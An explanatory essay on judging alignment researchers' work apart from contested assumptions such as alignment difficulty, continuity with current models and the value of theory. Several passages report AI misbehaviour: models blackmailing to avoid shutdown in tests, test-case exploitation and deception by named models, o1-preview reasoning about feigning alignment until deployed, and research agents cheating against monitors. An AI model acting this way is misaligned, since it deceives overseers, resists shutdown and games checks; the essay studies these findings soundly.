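# Judging an alignment researcher's work separately from the assumptions behind it

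## What is being judged: execution, taste and contested assumptions

AI alignment research is about making AI systems, especially ones much more capable than today's, reliably do what their developers intend. Alignment researchers disagree about how hard that is, how much experiments on existing models reveal about future ones, and whether mathematical theory helps. These disagreements complicate funding and hiring decisions in the field.

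Suppose a foundation asks a reviewer to assess a mathematician's application for three more years to study how an idealised agent should reason about itself. The reviewer expects advanced AI to grow out of current language models, and she thinks theorems about idealised agents will have no bearing on it. If she is right, the work will reduce no risk, however well the mathematician does it. But the foundation also wants to know whether the mathematician is a good researcher, and the reviewer's disagreement with the premise doesn't settle that. Knowing it will still be useful if the mathematician moves to another problem next year or the reviewer turns out to be wrong about the premise. And a foundation that treats every disagreement as a sign of incompetence will end up funding only people who share its forecasts, including some whose work is sloppy.

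### Execution and taste

An agenda is a researcher's or group's line of work together with the reasons for expecting it to reduce risk from AI. The reasons are part of the definition because two people can run the same experiment for different purposes. For example, one researcher might train a small model to lie in order to test a lie detector, while another might do so to learn whether lying arises easily. An agenda's assumptions, sometimes called a worldview, are the contested beliefs about AI that have to be true for the work to matter.

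Execution quality is how well someone does the work, given the question they chose. For a mathematician, it covers whether the proofs are correct and whether the definitions capture what she claims they do. For an experimenter, it covers the controls, the sample sizes, and whether the write-up includes failed runs. Pace also counts, relative to the money and people available.

Research taste is harder to define. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page (2025) describes it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. This definition combines two skills that a reviewer has reason to separate. Taste within an agenda is skill in choosing the next step once the problem is fixed, such as which experiment would separate two explanations, which lemma to attempt, or when to drop a special case because there is nothing more to learn from it. Taste between agendas is skill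 in choosing the problem. The mathematician uses the first when she decides to prove a result for two agents before trying it for many, and the second when she decides to study idealised agents rather than run experiments on language models. The second is harder to judge when the reviewer disagrees with the premise.

Neither kind is easy to measure. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, considers how much of his team's research AI models could take over. He lists research taste among the tasks that the team does not know how to evaluate reliably. He also says that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the team's time. But time is a poor measure of how much these decisions matter, since a researcher can pick a question in an afternoon and then spend a year on it.

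### Three contested assumptions

**Alignment difficulty.** Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks current strategies will be enough. According to *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), an overview by the AI news publication Transformer, he quit his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from the failures, because no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. He attributes this to how much capital new models need, how slowly they improve during training and how smooth progress has been. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, holds the opposing view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he rates most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very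 worried about later ones.

People with the two views would value one of Leike's results differently. In test scenarios, models from several companies had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers wrote new training data to target this behaviour, and Leike reports that the measured rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. To someone with Garriga-Alonso's view, this is what solving alignment looks like, and the field needs competent engineers to do more of it. Someone with Hubinger's view can accept the result but point out that the researchers could still read and understand what the models did, and would say the work worth funding is on overseeing systems whose actions people cannot check. Leike grants much of this, describing present alignment work as being on "easy mode" and the superhuman case as unsolved. But he thinks people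 need only align an AI researcher about as good as themselves, which can then take on the harder case. So he and Hubinger agree about present models and differ mainly in their forecasts.

The difficulty of alignment also affects how much one more good researcher helps. Extra research helps little if alignment is very easy or impossible, and most if the difficulty is in between. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks it is in between. According to Transformer, he has written that risk seems very responsive to how much people try.

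Part of the dispute is about what "alignment" means. In a comment on Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Dawn Drescher observed that people who work on decision theory usually mean something very demanding by alignment, while others mean only that the AI acts roughly as a well-intentioned person would. She thinks the demanding version is very hard to achieve and the modest one may be dangerous. Two reviewers who disagree about how hard alignment is may therefore mean different things by it.

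**Continuity with current models** is the assumption that what researchers learn from today's AI systems will hold for much more capable ones. Leike accepts it for the period he thinks matters, because he expects an automated alignment researcher to arrive through many incremental improvements to existing models, so that safeguards can improve along with them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects it. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's capabilities suddenly generalise very widely while its alignment does not generalise nearly as well. He thinks this would break many of the alignment properties the system had before.

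This disagreement most directly affects work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study the misbehaviour and test fixes. If continuity holds, a fix that works on this year's model organism is evidence about systems a few years from now, and a well-run study of this kind is among the more useful things a young researcher can do. If Soares is right, the same well-run study describes a kind of system that will no longer exist by the time it matters. He would look instead for work on what happens at the turn, which he considers neglected.

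Whether progress will be smooth and how difficult it will be are separate questions, though people's answers tend to go together. A researcher could expect smooth progress and still think the last part will be very hard.

**The value of theory.** MIRI's best-known research programme, agent foundations, starts with the mathematics of what it means for an agent to choose rationally, or to reason about a world that contains the agent itself (a problem called embedded agency). The case for theory depends on the other two assumptions. If developers can't learn by trying, failing and correcting, they need to understand the system before they build it, and theory is one of the few ways to do that. Soares, who wrote MIRI's agent foundations agenda with Benya Fallenstein, again represents this view. Hubinger makes the case for experiments. Transformer reports that he values model organisms because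 they provide "a testing ground for iteration", where success and failure are visible. His argument doesn't show that theory is useless, but a funder with a fixed budget has to trade theory off against experiments.

A reviewer who thinks theory is indispensable expects it to be slow and sees nothing wrong with three years without an experiment, while one who thinks theory is a distraction sees three wasted years. Both have based their judgment on how much they value theory, before reading any of the proofs.

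### Two camps, and the people outside them

People in the field loosely group researchers who share most of these assumptions into camps. Theory-first researchers start from concepts of agency and reasoning, generally think alignment is hard, and doubt that lessons from current models will carry over to future ones. Empirical researchers, whose work is sometimes called prosaic alignment, run experiments on existing models and generally expect much of what they learn to carry over. Each camp has at times dismissed the other's researchers along with their agenda.

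Many researchers fit neither description. Hubinger thinks the problem is hard and studies it through experiments. Researchers on AI control, an approach that began at Redwood Research, also run experiments on current models. But they look for safeguards that would work even if the model tried to get around them, so their work doesn't depend on optimism about alignment. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who commented on the polls by Brazilek and colleagues, expects no current approach to work and thinks whatever does work will be "something completely different". A reviewer who infers a researcher's assumptions from their camp will often get them wrong.

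### How far researchers are split

There is little survey evidence, and the samples are small, but it is enough to show that none of these assumptions is settled. In 2024, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that alignment researchers generally did not believe that the field was on track to solve alignment or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

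*Expert Survey*, by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed recent figures. They asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of areas of AI reliability and security research, a field wider than alignment, from 1 to 5. Importance was whether solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Tractability was whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They invited 515 people, and 53 took part, each rating only areas they knew.

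| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Model organisms | 4.07 | 3.86 | 15.70 | 14 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 10 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

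Practical work on monitoring and evaluation scored higher than theory, but this gives a funder only weak evidence against agent foundations. The tractability question is about measurable progress within two years, which someone who believes in slow foundational work would not expect, so the measure favors one side of the dispute. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage long-term directions. The scores also don't divide neatly between empirical and theoretical work. Feature and circuit analysis, which examines the internals of trained neural networks to see how they compute, is empirical, but it scored slightly below embedded agency, a theoretical topic.

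A reviewer learns more from the spread of the answers than from the averages. Specialists disagreed most about verifiable and robust architectures, where the variance was 2.63 on importance and 2.97 on tractability, followed by feature and circuit analysis. On a five-point scale, variances of 2.63 and 2.97 mean that a typical rating was more than one and a half points from the average, so some specialists must have rated the area near the top and others near the bottom. They agreed much more about work on uncovering hidden capabilities in models, which 16 people rated and where both variances were under 0.4.

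The closest figures on continuity are from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, whether existing machine-learning paradigms can produce artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed. If existing paradigms cannot, the systems that matter most will differ in kind from the ones researchers can now study. Safety researchers were the most inclined to agree, averaging 3.57 out of 5, against 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. But there were very few of them. Every average reported for the group is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that seven people answered, and Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a single fellowship. The answers also date from early 2025 at the latest,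 and opinion may well have changed since.

In a poll from the summer of 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to read a model's internal computations. The question bears on continuity, because a tool that works on today's models may fail on a model that is trying to evade it. Among readers who voted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 84% agreed. A panel of 14 researchers and writers was close to evenly split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought the tools would hold up given reasonable precautions in training, and another expected an arms race. CaML cautions that its panel probably cares more about animal welfare and extreme suffering than alignment researchers in general do, and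 the forum voters were self-selected.

Vague wording may exaggerate disagreement or hide it. One commenter on CaML's July questions said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he read the terms. Another wrote that agent foundations is neglected relative to everything else and that barely anyone is trying it. A reviewer could share that view or think it badly mistaken, and some informed people would agree either way.

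A researcher's estimate of AI risk can also change during their career. According to Transformer, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, and he meant the lower figure to hold even with no further progress on alignment. His skill as a researcher presumably changed much less.

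The reviewer assessing the mathematician's application is therefore in an ordinary position for this field. She rejects an assumption that other competent people accept, and evidence may yet change her mind or theirs. Meanwhile, she has to read the proofs, examine the mathematician's record of choices and write a recommendation. Which parts of her judgement of the mathematician still hold if she treats the agenda's assumptions as false?

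## Stating an agenda's assumptions and weighing them

To answer that, the reviewer has to know the mathematician's assumptions, and she may have them wrong. He may have written a lot about theorems and little about why they would make AI safer, so she could be partly rejecting her own guess at his reasons. She can deal with this by writing a half-page statement of his assumptions, in five steps.

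1. Write down the chain of claims that leads from "the researcher gets this result" to "risk from AI is lower". The chain starts with the result in hand because the chance of getting it depends on execution and taste, which she judges separately.
2. Mark each link that depends on alignment difficulty, on continuity with current models or on the value of theory. Some links depend on none of these, such as whether companies will bother to use a method.
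3. Send the statement to the researcher and ask whether he would sign it as his own reasons. If he wouldn't, rewrite it until he would.
4. For each link, name something people could observe in the next few years that would raise confidence in it, and something that would lower it.
5. Give each link a probability range, supposing that the links before it hold.

The probability that the result lowers risk is then the product P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × P(L₃ given L₁ and L₂), and so on. Four links at 70% each give about 24%. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) makes the same point about any plan with many assumptions that must all hold. The product can mislead because anyone can get a tiny number by breaking a plan they dislike into ten plausible links, so the reviewer should break down every agenda she compares in about the same detail. She should also look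 for other chains, because a result that could lower risk in several ways is worth more than any one chain suggests.

### Four cases for one agenda

The mathematician's proposal is part of MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), which aims to describe ideal reasoning mathematically. Many textbook models of an agent make simplifying assumptions, such as that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and is separate from the world it acts on. HRAD researchers try to do without these assumptions. Their results include logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, and proofs that programs able to reason about each other's code can cooperate.

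Rice and Manheim wanted to know how HRAD would make AI safer. They reviewed the published and informal arguments, consulted people who had taken a position, and found that researchers seemed to disagree about the mechanism. Supporters had sometimes used more than one argument, or left unclear which one they meant. Rice and Manheim distinguished four arguments for HRAD.

The most modest argument for HRAD research is incidental utility, the claim that the research produces something useful for safety, whether or not it is better than other research. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps people understand failures that come from flawed decision procedures in an AI.

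Several people at MIRI have made the deconfusion case, including Soares and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. They think people are confused about agency and reasoning, much as people were once confused about infinity or electromagnetism, and that nobody can align advanced AI while the confusion lasts. Yudkowsky compared the attempt to trying to send a rocket to the Moon before anyone had invented calculus. The case doesn't require a finished theory, since being much less confused might be enough.

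The precise specification case requires a theory of rationality exact enough that people could build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Abram Demski of MIRI has said he expects this to be possible at some point, though he doesn't necessarily claim to be working towards it.

In the prediction case, the theory would also have to cover agents that somebody else built by other methods. People could use it to predict roughly how any AI system will act, including an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim put the difference in terms of quantifiers. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict how the AI system x will act in a satisfying way". Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system, while prediction needs one that makes it true for all of them. They found no MIRI researcher who had made the prediction case, though John Wentworth,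 another alignment researcher, has said that he is working towards it.

They summarise the argument as a logical formula. HRAD is the most promising agenda if AI safety matters, and the machine-learning approaches to safety are unlikely to succeed, and at least one of three things is true:

- even an imprecise theory of rationality would help align advanced AI;
- people can find a precise theory and can use it to help align advanced AI;
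- people can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

The condition about machine-learning approaches is included because these are three cases for making HRAD the top priority. Rice and Manheim leave incidental utility out of the formula for the same reason. A foundation deciding on one grant doesn't need HRAD to be the top priority, and Rice and Manheim report wide agreement that the field should pursue several approaches at once.

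Objections to HRAD also differ in which cases for it they count against. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to support anything two or more levels above them, where the levels run from theory to machine learning to advanced AI. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, seems to doubt that a precise theory exists, because good reasoning may just be messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that a precise theory would help much even if people had one. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent, which is close to HRAD in spirit and doesn't seem to have been applicable to real systems. Dai worries that HRAD research could speed up AI capabilities, and gave this as a reason for abandoning decision theory. His objection counts against all four cases, including his own.

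Suppose the reviewer objects that there is no mathematical theory of rationality to find. Her objection is an argument against precise specification and prediction, but not yet against deconfusion. Demski more or less agrees with her. He wrote in 2018 that he doesn't think there is a "true rationality" out in the world, and that he works on agent foundations because he is still confused.

The four cases may not be exhaustive either. When Rice first set out the classification, one reader proposed working backwards by taking the research that mainstream AI developers will finish anyway, finding the smallest addition that would make aligned AI possible, and asking which questions people can already work on are likely to be part of that addition. A person could favour HRAD on those grounds without expecting it to produce a theory of rationality. Because a researcher's reasons may fall outside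 the four cases, it is hard to skip the third step, asking the researcher.

Suppose the mathematician chooses deconfusion. The statement might then look like this, with ranges invented for illustration.

| Link | Depends on | Would raise it | Would lower it | Reviewer's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. His account of self-reasoning clears up a confusion about real reasoners as well as about the formal model | Value of theory | Researchers outside MIRI use his concepts to state a problem they couldn't state before | Each new theorem needs another idealisation | 40–70% |
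| 2. Clearer concepts help people find or fix safety problems in systems that come from machine learning | Value of theory | An engineer finds a failure in a real model by looking for what the theory describes | Many more results with no such use | 5–20% |
| 3. The understanding reaches developers in time | None of the three | AI progress slows | Advanced AI arrives within a few years | 20–50% |
| 4. Developers would otherwise have failed | Alignment difficulty | Fixes that work on one generation of models fail on the next | Fixes keep working as models improve | 30–70% |

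Multiplying the low ends of her ranges gives about 0.1%, and multiplying the high ends gives about 5%. This overstates her uncertainty, since she is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction on every link. If the mathematician accepts all her numbers except the second, which he puts at 30–60%, he gets roughly 0.7% to 15%. They can then focus on the one thing they disagree about, whether clearer concepts about ideal reasoners help with neural networks.

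### An empirical agenda in the same form

Experiments on existing models also need their assumptions stated, though this is easy to overlook because everyone agrees that the models exist. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual catalogue by Arb Research, bluntly lists what some empirical agendas assume.

A developer may accidentally reward a model in training for mild misbehaviour, such as cheating on a coding test, and the model may then become more inclined to behave badly in general. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this by asking for the mild misbehaviour in the training prompt, so that the model learns to follow an odd instruction and the habit doesn't spread. According to the catalogue, this approach assumes that language models "don't seem very dangerous and might scale to AGI", that progress will be smooth, and that dangerous capabilities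 are harder to achieve than alignment. It also assumes that models form roughly human concepts, find deception hard without practice, and don't become mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that pursue internal goals of their own. Finally, it assumes that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour.

This list of assumptions is good as a first draft but not as a final one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives the same list for steering, a different method that alters a model's internal activations while it runs. Arb's team say they are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. Someone from AE Studio also complained in a comment on the review that the entry on its work had real links with invented titles and included a critique that didn't seem to exist. A researcher who works on inoculation prompting would probably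 reject several of the assumptions. The last one fits especially badly, since people invented inoculation prompting because training for one thing can cause bad behaviour elsewhere.

After the researcher's corrections, the statement might be shorter.

| Link | Depends on | Would raise it | Would lower it | Reviewer's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The method still works on much more capable models | Continuity | It works unchanged on the next two generations | It works on one generation and fails on the next | 30–70% |
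| 2. Dangerous behaviour in those models would come from misbehaviour that training rewards by accident | Alignment difficulty | Developers trace serious misbehaviour to particular rewards | A model conceals goals that nobody can trace to its training | 20–60% |
| 3. Developers use the method and wouldn't have found it without this researcher | None of the three | Companies adopt this researcher's version | Several companies publish the same idea independently | 5–20% |

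The product runs from 0.3% to about 8%, which overlaps with the reviewer's range for the mathematician. The numbers are made up, but the reason for the overlap is realistic. Her belief in continuity raises her estimate for the empirical proposal, while the third link lowers it because many other people do similar work. Arb's team estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on this kind of iterative improvement, "in some sense".

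Some empirical agendas have a theory of change that doesn't explain how the work would lower risk from more advanced systems. For pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers use simple tools to read and adjust a model's internals, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives a theory of change that ends with measurable benefits for present problems, such as detecting hidden goals. The reviewer should ask the researcher for the remaining steps.

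### Scales of difficulty and lists of target cases

Chris Olah of Anthropic suggested treating alignment difficulty as a spectrum, marked by projects such as building a steam engine and solving the mathematical problem P vs NP. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) made this more exact by matching each level to the techniques that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's overall situation.

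| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, because capable systems do roughly what their instructions mean |
| 2–3 | Careful feedback from people, then AI-generated feedback to cover edge cases |
| 4–6 | AI help in supervising work that people can't check alone, eventually with tools that read the model's internals |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
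| 8 | Theory that researchers work out in advance, because experiments come too late |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

Two of the boundaries correspond to assumptions that the camps dispute. The first is that above level 3, a system that earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to produce whatever people will approve of, so good behaviour no longer shows that it is aligned. The second is that Soares's sharp left turn happens above level 7.

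The scale helps with the fifth step. Instead of choosing one level, the reviewer can spread her probability over all ten, as in the example curves of the 2024 follow-up, *How difficult is AI alignment*. If she puts 35% on levels 1 to 3, 50% on levels 4 to 7 and 15% on levels 8 to 10, she thinks there is a 15% chance that we are in the kind of world where theory is most needed. The mathematician might put 70% there. The reviewer can also use her distribution to check whether she has been consistent between proposals.

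It also raises the possibility, which the probability chain leaves out, that good work could do harm. A technique that is not enough to align powerful systems may still make them look aligned and make them more useful, and so more widely deployed. The follow-up therefore suggests that people who expect high difficulty may do better to skip the lower-level techniques, at least where companies will develop those anyway. The reviewer should add a separate line about harm to each agenda's statement. For the empirical agenda, it would cover the risk of hiding failures, and for HRAD, Dai's worry about capabilities.

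The levels give only an order. One author judged that order, and also judged that difficulty jumps sharply between levels 5 and 6 and again between 7 and 8. What counts as "enough" also depends on what people need an aligned AI to do. Fairly simple techniques might be enough if the task is to automate alignment research, as Leike hopes, but they might not be if it is to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. The follow-up keeps both questions on one scale because people's answers to them tend to go together.

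Alignment being easy doesn't imply safety, either. Hubinger wrote that if developers only had to train away easily detected behaviour problems, the field would be in the steam-engine world and he would expect it to succeed. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that people would probably still die in that world unless governments and developers take extinction risk more seriously. The disagreement is about whether developers will use the methods they have. In the tables above, such links don't depend on any of the three contested assumptions, and they are easy to leave out.

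The scale is also getting old. In 2023 its author thought models like GPT-4 needed techniques between levels 2 and 3, about what developers were then using, so a reviewer should redo that placement for current models. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a more recent post, returns to Olah's version of the question and surveys progress so far.

Arb's team labels the agendas in its catalogue by the scenario researchers intend them for: average case, pessimistic or worst case. Steering is for the average case. Agent foundations and AI control are both for the worst case, though researchers in the first prove theorems and those in the second run experiments on language models. The catalogue also lists "orthodox" problems, taken from David Dalrymple's 2023 writing, with the number of agendas that might help with each. Twenty-four agendas bear on the difficulty of specifying human values, and six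 on the problem that an agent with a goal has reasons to resist shutdown. People who hold one view of the field assume that these problems are real. Tagging an agenda with a problem means that the agenda might help if the problem is real, but the researcher may not believe that it is.

### Why testing the assumptions is hard

An observation helps to decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an optimist was 95% sure that developers could train a measured bad behaviour out of current models, and a pessimist was 85% sure. If the developers succeed, the odds in favour of the optimist's view are multiplied by 0.95/0.85, about 1.12, so someone who was undecided moves from 50% to 53% confidence in that view. If they fail, the factor is 0.05/0.15, and the same person drops to 25%. Success on current models is weak evidence because most pessimists expected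 it too.

The forecasts differ most about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can try to produce the predicted failures in current models, but the results are hard to interpret. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to put a given goal above everything else. In one test the model reasoned that it should choose the strategy that would get it deployed and pursue its own goal afterwards. The follow-up to the ten levels treats this as a sign that level 4 failures are possible, but as limited evidence about how often they would arise, because the testers built the situation and left out many ordinary safeguards. Checking also takes more resources as difficulty rises. A high score on a truthfulness benchmark is good evidence at low levels, but at high levels even long, realistic simulations might give false reassurance.

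Some predictions have been tested, though. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike recalls that nobody knew beforehand whether developers could keep language models aligned while greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Some people had predicted that this would produce deceptive agents with unwanted goals. The first heavily trained models gave cause for concern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited flaws in test cases, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive. Later models did better on such measures, including the blackmail tests. An optimist concludes that the problem was visible and developers fixed it. A sceptic replies that developers will always remove the misbehaviour they can measure, so measured misbehaviour would fall even if unmeasured misbehaviour remained.

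*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) takes a middle position. It argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, but that the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. The graphs are "fake" because they illustrate the writer's intuitions, so they are considered opinion and add no new measurements.

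### The August 2026 result on automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this fixing themselves. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted its score for the other agents to see. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use benchmark data.

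The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, as measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

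For all ten failures, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all tests with Petri, an auditing tool that runs adversarial conversations with a model. Optimising against a single benchmark didn't give results that generalised.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the humans had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also started 30 runs from a human idea and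 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, with around 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on Petri, against 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that score, so the comparison overstates how well it did.

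Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan. None of these attempts became a reported result.

Someone who shares Leike's view would give this result a lot of weight. His plan depends on handing alignment research to AI systems, and here agents did a recognisable part of it for about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. The agents' work also generalised, which supports the continuity link for this kind of fix.

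Someone with Hubinger's view would focus on the words "well-characterized". Researchers could already detect and score every failure in the study, which is his condition for the steam-engine world. He says the field hasn't had much evidence to rule out a harder, Apollo-programme level of difficulty, and success on measurable failures was likely at either level of difficulty. Chen and colleagues say the result may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise, and that they didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training. Soares would presumably add that a model 4.7 times larger is still the same kind of model. A control researcher would look at the cheating, and at Chen and colleagues' remark that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

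On balance, the result should raise confidence in a link such as "AI agents can speed up work on measurable alignment failures" by a lot, and in "alignment is easy" by only a little. To test continuity more directly, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which failures the next generation of AI will show, using only what people knew about earlier generations. If such forecasts proved accurate over several generations, it would be hard to argue that each generation has to be understood from scratch.

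### Whether current systems are evidence at all

Some researchers think results like these are barely relevant to the alignment problem. In a 2023 interview Yudkowsky said people working on current systems "have not run into the actual problems of alignment". He expected advanced AI to come from something beyond present methods, and to surpass people quickly once it could improve while running. Because he thought current systems were a poor guide to advanced AI, he relied heavily on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting ice cream and inventing contraception. He concluded that training a system to optimise for one thing tends to produce a system that internally optimises for something else.

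Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%, answered him point by point. He mainly objects to the analogy with evolution. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets how a brain learns, and each person then learns from scratch. People in the ancestral world and people today are therefore different learners with different training data, whereas the question about AI is whether one trained system will keep behaving well in new circumstances. Two separate learners usually differ more than one learner does between two settings, so the analogy makes AI look less predictable than it is.

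Pope also defended continuity on the grounds that the new methods that have made AI more capable have usually combined well with existing alignment methods. He expects the remaining difficulties to be ordinary engineering problems. He proposed evaluating people who forecast alignment difficulty by how well they have judged the difficulty of machine learning in general, where there are many more examples. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images, didn't work on the first try, but according to their inventor they did, in under a day. One anecdote is weak evidence of anybody's calibration, but a reviewer could ask for a longer record.

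Pope argues well against treating evolution as a substitute for data, but the case is weaker for the systems that worry Hubinger and Leike, who agree that nobody has yet tested oversight of AI smarter than its overseers. One reader replied to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that we can learn something about the hard parts from current systems, since building them has shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. That seems right, and it should lower the probability of any chain of assumptions that requires capable systems to be ruthless optimisers from the start, though it leaves open what much more training would do.

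Pope concedes that alignment has few clear signals of whether an idea has failed. His example is "optimisation demons", self-reinforcing patterns that could in theory exploit flaws in a training process and take it over. Someone built a small artificial case in which gradient descent, the standard training method, produced one. About two and a half years later, someone else made the case a little more realistic by raising the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000. The results were very different and weakly suggested that demons are rarer in large systems, but people still disagreed about what either experiment meant. A reviewer can limit such disagreement by agreeing with the researcher beforehand on how each of them would interpret a result.

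### Two mistakes in writing the statement

The most common mistake in stating an agenda's assumptions is to word them as an opponent would. Rice and Manheim think critics of HRAD such as Dewey may have done this by attributing the prediction case to its supporters, even though no one at MIRI seems to have argued for it. The mistake would be understandable, since HRAD's supporters hadn't always made clear which case they were making. Another critic later said that on a couple of occasions his objections had missed what HRAD researchers' views depended on, partly because nobody had set out the position and he had to work it out himself before rebutting it.

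The two versions can sound alike. A reviewer might write that the mathematician "thinks theorems will tell us what any AI will do", while the mathematician himself might agree with something like "until we understand how a reasoner can think about itself, we will fail to recognise some failures when we see them". The reviewer's version is easy to reject, but rejecting it doesn't address the mathematician's reasons. Theorists make the same mistake about experimenters. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* sums up the attitude well: "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities". Whether a technique counts as alignment research depends on the difficulty level at which it becomes sufficient, and nobody knows that yet.

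The other mistake is to accept an assumption that no observation could affect. At level 8 of the difficulty scale, dangerous behaviour appears too fast for anyone to respond, or only after deployment. Someone who holds this view can dismiss every good result on earlier systems as what they expected. The optimist's equivalent is the belief that the next round of training will fix whatever goes wrong. Under probability theory, a person's present confidence is the weighted average of what it would be after a good result and after a bad one, so if a bad result would lower it, a good result has to raise it at least slightly. Pope accused Yudkowsky of breaking this rule. On one reading, Yudkowsky had said that if he was wrong about something, the problem would probably turn out to be harder. But someone whose arguments mostly point towards doom should become more hopeful, on average, when one of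 them fails.

An assumption like this may still be true, and a sharp left turn could happen without warning. The reviewer should ask the researcher for an earlier sign, such as smaller jumps in ability after which a model's alignment training stopped working. If the researcher can't think of one, the reviewer writes "none" in the column for observations and keeps her range wide. She should use the same range in the funding decision whatever she finds in the proofs, because neither a correct theorem about idealised agents nor a mistake in its proof changes how likely a sharp left turn is.

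## Judging the work on its own assumptions

A reader who doubts a paper's assumptions can still judge its proofs. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. "All planets are made of cheese, Mars is a planet, so Mars is made of cheese" is valid but not sound. "Some planets have rings, Saturn is a planet, so Saturn has rings" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If she checks only whether she agrees with the conclusions, she will reject the first argument and accept the second, and learn nothing about the quality of the reasoning in either.

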